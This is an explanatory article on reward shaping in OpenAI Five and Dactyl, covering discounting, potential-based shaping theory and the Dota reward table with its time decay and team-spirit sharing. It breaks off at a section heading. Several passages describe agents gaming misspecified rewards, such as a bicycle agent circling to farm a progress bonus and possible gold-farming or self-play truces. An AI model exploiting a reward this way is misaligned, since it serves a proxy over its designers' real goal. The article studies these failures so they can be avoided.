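# Hand-engineered reward shaping in OpenAI Five and Dactyl

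## Rewards, discounting and the two tasks

OpenAI Five and Dactyl are two machine-learning systems that OpenAI developed in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI Five played the team computer game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Dactyl controlled a five-fingered robot hand and turned a block on its palm to whatever orientation the researchers specified. Both systems learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. OpenAI's researchers wrote the reward rules by hand, and the rules covered much more than the final result. A Dota character earned reward for picking up gold long before the game was won, and the robot hand earned reward for every small turn of the block in the right direction. This practice is called reward shaping. It can greatly speed up learning,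 but it can also teach a program unwanted behavior.

### Basic terms

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent picks an action according to its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed so far. (In both OpenAI systems, the policy was a neural network with a memory.) The environment then moves into a new state, and the reward function, which someone has to supply, gives the agent a number called the reward. An episode is a single run from start to finish, such as one game.

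An agent that grabbed the largest reward on offer at each step would play badly, since good moves often cost something now. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one; with γ = 0.999, it has 90 percent. A low γ makes the agent short-sighted, while a γ very close to 1 gives weight to events so distant that luck can obscure the effect of the agent's own choices. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many episodes, because both the environment and the policy involve chance.

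A sparse reward arrives only when the agent wins, loses or completes the task. A shaped reward adds terms for progress along the way. Designers usually add these terms to help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions, or which member of a team, led to a reward.

Both systems learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between gathering experience with the current policy and updating the network several times on that experience. The updates make actions more likely if they turned out better than the policy's average and less likely if they turned out worse. To keep a single batch of experience from ruining a working policy, PPO also removes any incentive to move an action's probability far (typically more than 20 percent) from what it was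 when the agent took the action.

### Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Three main paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and defensive towers guard the lanes. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps constantly march along the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns players gold, which buys items, and experience, which strengthens their hero's abilities. A hero that dies returns after a delay. Teams therefore spend most of a game fighting over resources and territory, and the ancient's fall late in the game results from advantages that one team built up much earlier.

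A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. The software runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions for each hero per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) compares this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. At each decision, the network received some 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Five copies of one network played the five heroes. OpenAI simplified the game somewhat by limiting it to 17 of the 117 heroes and using hand-written scripts for tasks such as deciding which items to buy.

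The agent learned by self-play, playing against its latest version in 80 percent of games and older versions in the rest. OpenAI tracked its progress with TrueSkill, a rating computed from wins and losses. On the scale for the five-a-side game, an agent that plays at random is rated 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80 percent of the time. The version that beat the champions was rated 254. During the ten months of training, the game's publisher repeatedly released new versions and the team repeatedly changed its own code, so the engineers developed techniques, which they called surgery, for altering the network or the game and then continuing the same training run. In 2019 they also trained a second full agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. It needed about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98 percent of its games against the finished OpenAI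 Five.

### Dactyl

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial model with 24 degrees of freedom. In the task that Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, a block starts on the palm and the policy has to turn it to a target orientation without dropping it. Once the block is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, a new target appears, and this repeats until the block falls. In training, an episode also ends if the policy reaches 50 targets in a row or fails to reach one within 8 seconds. The policy makes a decision every 80 milliseconds, so it has at most 100 decisions to reach each target, far fewer than it takes to play a game of Dota.

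The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation, varying friction, masses and many other properties from one episode to the next so that it would work on a real hand, which no simulator matches exactly. Training with this variation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years in a simulator with fixed properties. In ten trials on the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 50 in simulation. The policy received rewards only in simulation, so the reward function could rely on the block's exact orientation, which is known in a simulator but has to be measured in a laboratory.

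Andrychowicz and colleagues used the Dota team's distributed version of PPO without modification. But the rewards had to suit each task, and both teams rewarded more than success alone.

### Why a final result teaches slowly

Suppose a Dota agent received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing else. Its policy is random at first, and in the earliest games "the heroes walk aimlessly around the map" (OpenAI, 2018). One side still wins every completed game in self-play, but the only feedback on 20,000 decisions by each of five heroes is a single number. PPO will make the winners' actions more likely, including their mistakes, and the mistakes cancel out only over a great many games.

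Suppose a small skill, such as landing the killing blow on a creep, raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to 50.1 percent. Telling that difference from luck by counting wins would take about two million games with the skill and two million without. A reward for the gold earned would reflect the benefit within seconds. PPO does better than this rough calculation suggests, because it also trains a network to predict the return from the current state, which filters out some of the luck. OpenAI also reported 180 years of play per day, or about two million games, and at that scale a win/loss signal is still useful, though it is weak and takes many games to learn from.

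For the robot hand, the first difficulty is reaching any target at all. Only about one in 300 possible orientations lies within 0.4 radians of a given target, and a hand that moves its fingers at random can easily drop the block before it reaches one. Until then, a reward for reached targets alone doesn't indicate which way to turn the block. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists exploration and credit assignment among the things that sparse and delayed rewards make harder. It also describes an older idea that applies to both, the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward. On this account, shaping works by making that number small.

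### Bonuses an agent can farm

The obvious way to shorten the wait is to reward the agent for signs of progress, but this can go badly wrong. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a soccer robot that earns a small reward for getting the ball, in the hope that this will lead to goals. The robot can collect so much reward for touching the ball that scoring hardly matters. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

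Klassen (2016), in a set of university slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical version of the bicycle example. Four stops lie in a row, followed by the goal. Riding between neighboring stops in either direction gives a reward of −1, and riding from the fourth stop into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every ride between stops that leads toward the goal. A forward ride now gives 2 and a backward ride still gives −1, so a rider gains 1 by going from the first stop to the second and back, and can repeat the trip forever.

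Whether circling beats going to the goal depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.998, circling endlessly between the first two stops returns about 251 and riding straight to the goal returns about 105, so the bonus makes it better never to arrive. With γ = 0.99, circling returns only about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the same faulty bonus does no visible harm. A designer who tested the reward with a short-sighted agent would miss the fault, and could then run into it after raising γ to make the agent plan further ahead.

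### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their recipe starts by giving every state s a score, the potential Φ(s), which expresses how promising the state looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the shaping term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. Adding F provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

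The proof takes a few lines. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The shaping terms contribute to the return

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later term except the last. The sum collapses to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends at sₙ, the designer sets the potential of final states to zero, so the first term disappears. If the episode goes on forever, the first term approaches zero because γⁿ does, provided the potential is bounded. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays best, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025)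 points out that the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

For the bicycle, let the potentials of the four stops be 0, 3, 6 and 9, and that of the goal 0. With γ = 0.998, riding from the first stop to the second earns a bonus of 2.994. Riding back earns −3, which is −2.994 when discounted by one step, so the lap adds nothing. On the direct route, the deduction of 9 on arrival cancels the bonuses collected between the stops, after discounting.

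| Reward | Return for riding straight to the goal | Return for circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 96.4 | −500 |
| With a bonus of 3 per forward ride | 105.4 | 250.8 |
| With potential-based shaping | 96.4 | −500 |

The two potential-based figures equal the original ones because the first stop has a potential of 0. If its potential were 5, both figures would be 5 lower, and the direct ride would still lead by the same margin. As Bahrpeyma notes, individual moves around a loop can still bring a positive bonus. However, the agent cannot gain a net bonus by completing the loop.

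Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, as the bonus of 3 was with γ = 0.99, but someone has to check.

### Stating the goal and helping the learner

A reward function both specifies the goal and guides the learner toward it. A win/loss reward in Dota specifies the goal almost perfectly but gives the learner little guidance. The bicycle bonus was meant only to guide the learner, but it accidentally changed the specified goal.

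*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recommends that designers "separate the definitional concern from the training concern" by writing a reward that expresses the task faithfully, then putting any further knowledge into a potential. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction formally. The agent trains on R + F, the task reward plus the shaping term, but is still judged by R. One can then ask separately whether the best policy under R + F is still best under R, and whether R + F is easier to learn from. There is plenty of room to make learning easier because, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) observes, countless reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior, and the choice of reward has a large effect on how fast an agent learns it.

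Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if Φ(s) equals the return that the best policy would earn from s under the original reward. For the four stops and γ = 0.998, those values are about 96.4, 97.6, 98.8 and 100. With these as potentials, every ride toward the goal earns exactly 0 in total and every ride away immediately loses about 2.4. The agent no longer has to look ahead, and the credit assignment problem is gone. But anyone who knows these values has already solved the task, so in practice a designer has to guess them. Ng and colleagues based their guesses on the distance to the goal and, in a grid where the agent had to pick up flags in order, on the number of flags it already had. A Dota player makes the same kind of estimate when judging a position by its gold and surviving towers.

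The theorem guarantees only that adding a potential-based term doesn't change the goal. A badly chosen potential is as safe in this respect as a good one, but it may slow learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared sensible potentials with ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale. That lower sensitivity may matter more than speed to people who tune rewards by hand. The proof also applies only to optimal policies, which a large neural network may not reach in a finite amount of training. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with deep networks in which adding a constant to the potential affected learning, even though in theory it doesn't change which policy is best.

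The theorem does not cover OpenAI's Dota reward. Berner and colleagues say that the aim was to win, that they used a more detailed reward to simplify credit assignment, and that they modeled it "loosely" on potential-based shaping without its guarantees. For example, a hero that gained gold kept the reward even if it later lost the gold, whereas a potential based on current gold would have taken the reward back. Terms meant to help the agent learn could therefore change the goal it was training for. Dactyl's reward also combined the two jobs, with a bonus for reaching the target, credit for turning the block toward it and a penalty for dropping the block.

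Both teams had a measure of success separate from the reward. For OpenAI Five it was games won, summarized in TrueSkill, and for Dactyl it was the number of targets reached in a row. An agent that had learned to collect gold at the expense of winning would have earned a high reward but a low TrueSkill rating.

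## The reward table of OpenAI Five

OpenAI's first Dota program played a one-against-one version of the game and beat several leading professionals in August 2017. At first, OpenAI published almost nothing about how it worked. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, doubted that the reward was simply 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and guessed that it also included experience, gold or health. Irpan would have been more impressed if the reward had depended only on winning and losing, and warned that tuning a shaped reward "can be a huge pain". Four days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) confirmed that the bot was rewarded both for winning and for "basic metrics like health and last hits". A last hit is the killing blow on a creep, and only the player who lands it gets the creep's gold.

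At the start of a one-against-one match, players walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place closer to their own tower. OpenAI trained this skill separately with a "creep block" reward, because it is used before the opponent appears. The reward may not have been necessary, since OpenAI later reported that a program for two-against-two play learned the skill without it, after a team member left the program training during a vacation.

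The five-on-five game has far more that a designer might want to reward, and the list for OpenAI Five grew to 21 entries. Team members chose them at the start of the project from their knowledge of Dota and made only small changes afterwards. Most are things that human players watch to judge how a game is going.

### The weights

Berner and colleagues give the final version:

| Event | Weight | Who receives it | Details |
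|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team | |
| Damage to the ancient | 5 | Team | For all of its health; less in proportion for partial damage |
| First-tier tower | 2.25 | Team | The outermost tower in a lane |
| Second-tier tower | 3 | Team | |
| Third-tier tower | 4.5 | Team | |
| Fourth-tier tower | 2.25 | Team | One of the two towers beside the ancient |
| Barracks | 6 | Team | Losing them strengthens the enemy's creeps |
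| Shrine | 2.25 | Team | A building that heals heroes |
| Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | Team | For destroying the last enemy barracks |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Team | An item that revives its holder, won by killing the monster Roshan |
| Death of the courier | −2 | Team | The courier carries items from the shop to the heroes |
| Experience gained | 0.002 | Solo | Per point |
| Gold gained | 0.006 | Solo | Per unit; the hero keeps this reward after spending or losing the gold |
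| Gold spent | 0.0006 | Solo | Per unit, for items bought without the courier |
| Change in health | 2 | Solo | For the hero's full health, along a curve |
| Change in mana | 0.75 | Solo | For the hero's full mana, which it uses to cast spells |
| Hero's own death | −1 | Solo | |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo | |
| Last hit | −0.16 | Solo | |
| Deny | 0.15 | Solo | Killing one of one's own creeps so that the enemy gains less from it |
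| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo | Per second, in the early part of training games |

A Solo reward goes only to the hero responsible, while a Team reward goes in full to all five heroes. Destroying a first-tier tower therefore gives each hero 2.25 points, or 11.25 in total, while collecting 375 gold gives 2.25 points to one hero. During training, OpenAI gradually replaced each hero's own reward with the team's average, using a setting called team spirit. Under full sharing, 375 gold gives each hero only 0.45 points, while the tower still gives each hero 2.25.

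### Gold, experience and the negative entries

Gold's weight looks like the smallest in the table, but its effect is one of the largest. At least early in the game, a hero needs only 833 gold to earn as much reward as it would for winning, and it collects many times that amount over a full match. The table has entries for kills and last hits because of gold's large effect. In his slides *OpenAI Dota 2 5v5 Agent Teardown*, Chauhan listed killing an enemy hero among the negative rewards with a question mark after it, and the entry does look like a mistake at first.

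The table already rewards the gold and experience that a hero kill brings, so its entry for the kill itself is negative, at −0.6. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, these earn 1.8 and 0.4 points, and the −0.6 reduces the total from 2.2 to 1.6. The agent therefore still has a strong reason to kill. The entry of −0.16 for a last hit also offsets part of the reward for gold and experience. Berner and colleagues put the total for a last hit at about 0.4 after this deduction, so the gold and experience must contribute roughly 0.56.

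The sign of that entry differs between sources. *Open AI 5*, a student report by Kollortz, reproduces weights that OpenAI had published earlier, in which a last hit earns +0.16 and a deny 0.2. OpenAI may have changed the weights, or one of the two tables may contain an error. Berner and colleagues explain that the entry reduces a reward that is already high, which makes sense only with the minus sign.

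OpenAI estimated that its one-against-one bot could get about 97 of a possible 101 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane, whereas a professional commentator judged OpenAI Five's last-hitting in June 2018 to be about average for Dota players. This comparison does not show that the reward table entry affected how the agents played, because the two programs differed in many other ways. OpenAI's explanation was that heroes that group up to attack towers have less time to collect gold, a loss that strong players often accept.

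The table has no row for assists, where a hero helps with a kill that a teammate finishes, although OpenAI had named them among the metrics behind the reward. The programmer of luafun, an independent Dota bot that reuses OpenAI's reward weights, notes in the code that the gold and experience from an assist already reward it.

luafun also shows why it matters what happens to the reward when a hero goes shopping. Its score for a hero counts 0.006 for each unit of gold in hand and 0.0006 for each unit already spent. If the hero buys an item for 1,000 gold, the score falls by 5.4, and an agent that tried to maximize the score would have a reason to hoard. Under OpenAI's rule the hero keeps the 6 points that it earned for the gold, and gets 0.6 more if it buys the item without the courier. OpenAI also left most purchases to scripts, so even a badly chosen shopping incentive would have had limited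 room to do harm.

### The health curve

A hero with 90 percent of its health is in little danger, while one with 10 percent may die from the next blow. A reward proportional to health would treat the loss of ten percentage points the same in both cases. Berner and colleagues instead used a curve. If x is the fraction of health that a hero has left, its value is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

The value is 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a fully healthy one. At half health it is (0.5 + 1 − 0.0625) / 2, or about 0.72. The table multiplies changes in this value by 2, so a hero loses about 0.56 points as its health falls from full to half and about 1.44 as it falls from half to zero. It loses about 0.10 points for the first tenth of its health and 0.44 for the last.

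Healing earns back the points that the same loss of health would subtract. A spell that restores half of a hero's maximum health is worth 1.13 points if the hero was at 10 percent, and 0.56 if it was at 50 percent. The agent therefore has a reason to heal whoever needs it most, even without an explicit rule. The team never tuned this curve after setting it.

A loss of one or two points evidently didn't stop either the one-against-one bot or OpenAI Five from taking risks for a larger gain. In August 2017, a new version of the one-against-one bot began losing a lot of health in the first wave of a match. OpenAI's engineers considered going back to an earlier version, until they noticed that the bot was baiting its opponents into attacking and played very well from there. Berner and colleagues likewise found that the final OpenAI Five was more willing than human players to attack with a badly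 wounded hero when the risk was worth taking.

### Buildings

Attackers earn two-thirds of the reward for a building gradually, in proportion to the damage they do, and the remaining third all at once when the building falls. For a first-tier tower, these parts are 1.5 and 0.75. A team that gets the tower down to half health and then has to retreat has earned 0.75 points per hero, whereas a reward for destruction alone would have given it nothing. The lump sum gives the team a reason to return and destroy the tower.

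Kollortz's list confirms the split. It contains only the bonuses for destroying a building, and each is exactly a third of the later total: 0.75 for a first-tier tower, 1 for a second-tier tower, 1.5 for a third-tier tower and 2 for barracks. The total for a tower rises with each tier up to the third, which guards the entrance to the base. It falls back to 2.25 for each of the two towers beside the ancient, even though a team has to destroy them to win.

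### Subtracting the enemy's rewards

Nearly everything in the table benefits the hero that earns it, but not all of it hurts the other team. Both teams can collect gold and experience from creeps for as long as the game lasts. If all ten heroes avoided each other and each collected 400 gold and 500 experience per minute, each would earn 3.4 points per minute. Prolonging the game by ten minutes would then be worth 34 points to each hero, compared with 5 for winning.

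Self-play makes this a real danger. In most training games the same network controls both teams, so if it starts to leave opponents alone, both teams do, and the learning algorithm reinforces the behavior on both sides. The network could therefore drift into a truce that two human teams would have to arrange.

OpenAI ruled this out by changing how it calculated every hero's reward:

final reward = own reward − average reward of the five enemies

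Each of the ten peaceful heroes in the example now earns 3.4 − 3.4 = 0 per minute. Two teams that traded towers of equal value at the same moment would also gain nothing. The ten final rewards always add up to zero, because each team's total is counted once and then cancelled when the team's average is subtracted from each of the five opposing heroes. OpenAI said the subtraction was meant to prevent the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both sides profit.

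The subtraction also spreads the effects of individual events. Take the kill from before, at the start of a game, with no sharing among teammates and leaving aside changes in health. The killer earns 1.6 and the victim −1, so the average is 0.32 on the killer's team and −0.2 on the victim's:

| Hero | Own reward | Minus enemy average | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 1.6 | +0.2 | 1.8 |
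| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Victim | −1 | −0.32 | −1.32 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

A hero on the far side of the map thus loses a third of a point for a death it could not have prevented. Making the rewards cancel in this way adds noise to the training signal.

The subtraction does not tie the reward to winning. Only a lead over the enemy now counts, but a lead in gold still earns reward whether or not the team goes on to win. If every hero on one team earns 100 more gold per minute than its opponents, each gains 0.6 points per minute from that lead alone.

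### Rewards that shrink during the game

Heroes become much more powerful over the course of a match, so they gain gold and experience faster. A hero that struggles to kill a single creep in the opening minutes may later kill a whole group with one spell. The experience table in luafun's code, written for a somewhat later version of Dota, gives an idea of the growth. A hero needs 5,550 experience points to reach level 10, which would earn it 11 points of reward. Going from level 20 to level 25 takes 10,500 experience points and would earn it 21.

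This matters because large rewards tend to bring large deviations from the expected return, and these dominate PPO's updates. Berner and colleagues explain that without a correction, training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20, 0.22 after 30 and 0.13 after 40. It halves about every 13.6 minutes.

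When a first-tier tower falls at the 10-minute mark, the time factor reduces each attacker's reward from the table value of 2.25 to 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35. The defenders earned nothing from this event, so nothing is subtracted from the attackers' reward. Each defender starts from 0 and has the attackers' average subtracted, which gives −1.35. Each attacker's reward would have been 1.74 at 5 minutes and 0.81 at 20.

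Besides balancing the learning signal, the time factor makes the same achievement worth more if it comes early, which gives the agents a reason to hurry. In June 2018 OpenAI observed that OpenAI Five moved on from the opening phase sooner than its opponents and grouped up to take towers before they could organize a defense. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced the agents' style, but they didn't run an experiment to isolate the effect of the time factor. Fast attacks are also a good way to win even without the time factor.

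### Towers compared with victory

Taken at face value, the table makes winning look like a minor matter. Each side has eleven towers, three in each lane and two beside the ancient, and together they are worth 33.75 points to every attacking hero, nearly seven times as much as the win. The time factor changes the comparison a good deal. The last two columns below assume that the towers fall in four stages, ten minutes apart:

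| Towers | Number | Weight | Sum before scaling | Time of fall | Sum after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | 3 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 10 min | 4.05 |
| Second tier | 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 min | 3.24 |
| Third tier | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 30 min | 2.92 |
| Fourth tier | 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 40 min | 0.58 |
| All | 11 | | 33.75 | | 10.79 |

A team can win without destroying all of them. If it breaks through a single lane on the same schedule and takes the two towers at the ancient, the towers it destroys earn about 4 points, slightly less than the 5 for winning. Destroying the ancient adds another 5 for the damage, but this reward shrinks to 0.65 by 40 minutes.

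Gold is harder to keep in proportion. The lead of 100 gold per minute, held for 40 minutes, is worth about 10 points to each hero even after scaling, which is twice the reward for winning. The reward for winning stays fixed at 5 while the other rewards shrink as the game goes on. In the first minute, a hero would earn as much from 833 gold as from victory. After 40 minutes it would take about 6,400 gold, so an agent choosing between killing more creeps and attacking the enemy base has a much stronger reason to attack than it did at the start.

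These sums leave out discounting, which has the opposite effect for most of the match. In the tenth minute, a victory half an hour away counts for far less than a tower about to fall. In practice, the shaped terms therefore guided early play almost entirely, and they had to be good enough to lead the agents to positions from which they could win.

### Why the shaping theorem does not apply

Ng, Harada and Russell proved their guarantee for a single agent, but Dota has two teams that respond to each other. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the guarantee to games with several players. If every player's bonus is potential-based, the bonuses don't change the game's Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. For any other kind of bonus,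 as in the single-agent case, there is some game in which the guarantee fails.

Parts of OpenAI's reward come close to potential-based shaping. The health term is the change in a score Φ of the hero's state, so a hero that loses health and then recovers it gets zero net reward from this term, apart from the time factor. Potential-based shaping would use γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but OpenAI used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small reward at each step for being healthy. With γ = 0.998 and full health, the extra reward is 0.004 per decision, and its discounted sum over an unlimited future is at most 2 points. Subtracting the enemy's average preserves the potential-based form, since the difference between two potentials is itself a potential.

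Heroes kept the reward for gold they no longer had, so the gold reward doesn't fit a potential based on current gold. A potential based on all the gold a hero has ever earned, a number that never falls, doesn't fit either, because the theorem requires the potential to return to zero at the end of the game. A hero that had earned 20,000 gold would therefore lose 120 points in the last step (ignoring the time factor), whereas OpenAI's heroes kept those points.

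The same goes for buildings. A tower cannot be rebuilt, so no agent can earn its reward twice, and in this respect the tower bonus is much safer than the bicycle bonus from the previous section. But the team keeps the reward after the game ends. Before scaling, a team that destroys all eleven towers and wins earns 19.5 points per hero more than a team that destroys five and wins through a single lane, though the two results are equally good under the original goal.

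Other events can recur without limit. New creeps keep arriving, and a hero earns 0.15 points for each one it denies. Roshan respawns, and each time a team gains the Aegis it earns 5 points before scaling, as much as for winning the game. Killing Roshan repeatedly is not obviously bad play, because the Aegis is useful, but the agent would have the same incentive to collect it even if the game were almost certainly won.

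The time factor breaks the form in another way. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the theorem, due to Devlin and Kudenko, in which the potential may change over time. Each step must then use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters, so a decline in the potential reduces the agent's reward even if its state stays the same. OpenAI scaled the rewards for changes in state but did not subtract this decline. A hero that heals from near death to full health at 10 minutes gains about 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If it loses all that health at 20 minutes, its reward falls by only 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so it returns to the same state with a net gain of 0.48.

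Together, the kept rewards and the time factor can leave the losing team with more reward than the winning team. Suppose a team destroys all three first-tier towers at 10 minutes, all three second-tier towers at 20 and two third-tier towers at 30, for a total of 9.23 points per hero. At 45 minutes, the opponents destroy the three towers in one lane, the two barracks behind them, the two towers at the ancient and the ancient. These would be worth 31.25 points at the start of a game, but at 45 minutes they bring only 3.14. Counting only buildings and the result, without discounting, each hero on the losing team finishes with 9.23 − 3.14 − 5 ≈ 1.1 points, and each hero on the winning team with about −1.1.

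Without the time factor, the losing team in that game would have finished at −11.5. With potential-based terms, it would have finished at −5 whatever it did along the way. Such comebacks are uncommon, because a team that has taken eight towers usually wins.

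## Team spirit and the sharing of reward among five heroes

Ten of the 21 entries in OpenAI Five's reward table go to a single hero. If heroes kept these rewards, each would have a reason to take gold that a teammate could put to better use. Splitting everything equally among the five would remove that conflict, but a hero's reward would no longer show whether that hero had helped earn it. OpenAI used team spirit to move gradually from separate rewards toward full sharing.

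The difficulty arises because five copies of one network act at the same time. If one hero lands a last hit while another wanders aimlessly, and both receive the same share of the reward, PPO makes both actions more likely. Since the copies have identical parameters, the other four heroes also become more likely to wander. As with a win/loss reward, such errors cancel out only over many games. Berner and colleagues warn that detailed rewards can backfire in this way.

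OpenAI gave the heroes no explicit channel for communication. Each copy of the network receives nearly the same information about the game, including its teammates' positions and health. Whether it uses that information to help them depends largely on the reward.

### How the reward is divided

Let ρᵢ be the reward that hero i earns from the table, and ρ̄ the average of these rewards over the five heroes on its team. With team spirit τ (tau), a number from 0 to 1, the hero receives

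rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

The five values of ρᵢ add up to 5ρ̄, so the five values of rᵢ add up to (1 − τ)5ρ̄ + τ5ρ̄, which is also 5ρ̄. Team spirit therefore changes only how the team's reward is divided. If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, the average is 0.2 and the division looks like this:

| Team spirit τ | Hero that earned 1 | Each of its four teammates | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
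| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The Team entries stay the same at any τ, because all five heroes already receive equal amounts. Sharing also leaves each team's average unchanged, so it doesn't interfere with subtracting the enemy's average. For the hero kill in the previous section, full sharing gives every hero on the killer's team 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52 points and every hero on the victim's team −0.52.

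Team spirit can change which action gives a hero more reward. Suppose a hero heals a badly wounded teammate from 10 to 60 percent of its health and uses 40 percent of its own mana to do so. The teammate gains 1.13 points and the healer loses 0.3. The healer's immediate reward is then −0.3 at τ = 0, −0.16 at τ = 0.3, 0.07 at τ = 0.8 and 0.17 at τ = 1, and it crosses zero at about τ = 0.64. A healer at τ = 0 might still cast the spell, since a living teammate can help to destroy towers, which rewards every hero, but this benefit comes later and is less certain.

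### Why sharing adds noise

When heroes fully share their Solo rewards, teammates' earnings carry four-fifths of the weight in each hero's reward. PPO subtracts a predicted return, which removes the part of those earnings that the network could predict, but the variation due to luck remains.

A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Assume that the five heroes' earnings vary independently and by the same amount, and that some action benefits only the hero that takes it. Sharing multiplies the action's effect on that hero's reward by 1 − 0.8τ and adds the luck of four teammates, each multiplied by 0.2τ. To detect the effect as reliably as without sharing, training needs more samples by a factor of

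1 + 4(0.2τ)² / (1 − 0.8τ)²

This comes to about 1.02 at τ = 0.3, 1.11 at τ = 0.5, 1.79 at τ = 0.8 and 5 at τ = 1. In this model, moderate sharing barely raises it, and most of the increase comes between τ = 0.8 and τ = 1. Real teammates' rewards are not independent, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously.

Research on larger teams describes the same problem. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) traces the variance of the gradient, the estimated direction in which training should change an agent's policy, to two sources. One is the agent's own exploration. The other is its teammates' actions, and the variance from this source grows in proportion to the number of teammates. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) concludes that larger teams therefore need more data. According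 to a theorem in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), agents that share their reward become unable to assign credit at all as the team grows without bound, so one big team can do worse than several small ones.

The variance alone can mislead, because noise matters only relative to the effect of the agent's own action. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyzes a toy problem in which each agent chooses between two actions. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the gradient falls, but the effect of each agent's own action shrinks faster than the noise. The chance that a training step goes in the right direction therefore falls exponentially.

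Berner and colleagues started with a low τ, which reduced gradient variance early in training and gave heroes a clearer reward for learning to fight on their own. This loses little at that stage, because the first skills a hero learns, such as landing last hits, mostly benefit that hero. Later, a low τ becomes a handicap because a hero's reward leaves out most of the benefit its actions bring to teammates. The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, so that every action would serve the whole team. Even then, training maximized the shaped reward rather than the chance of winning.

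### The schedules and the ablation

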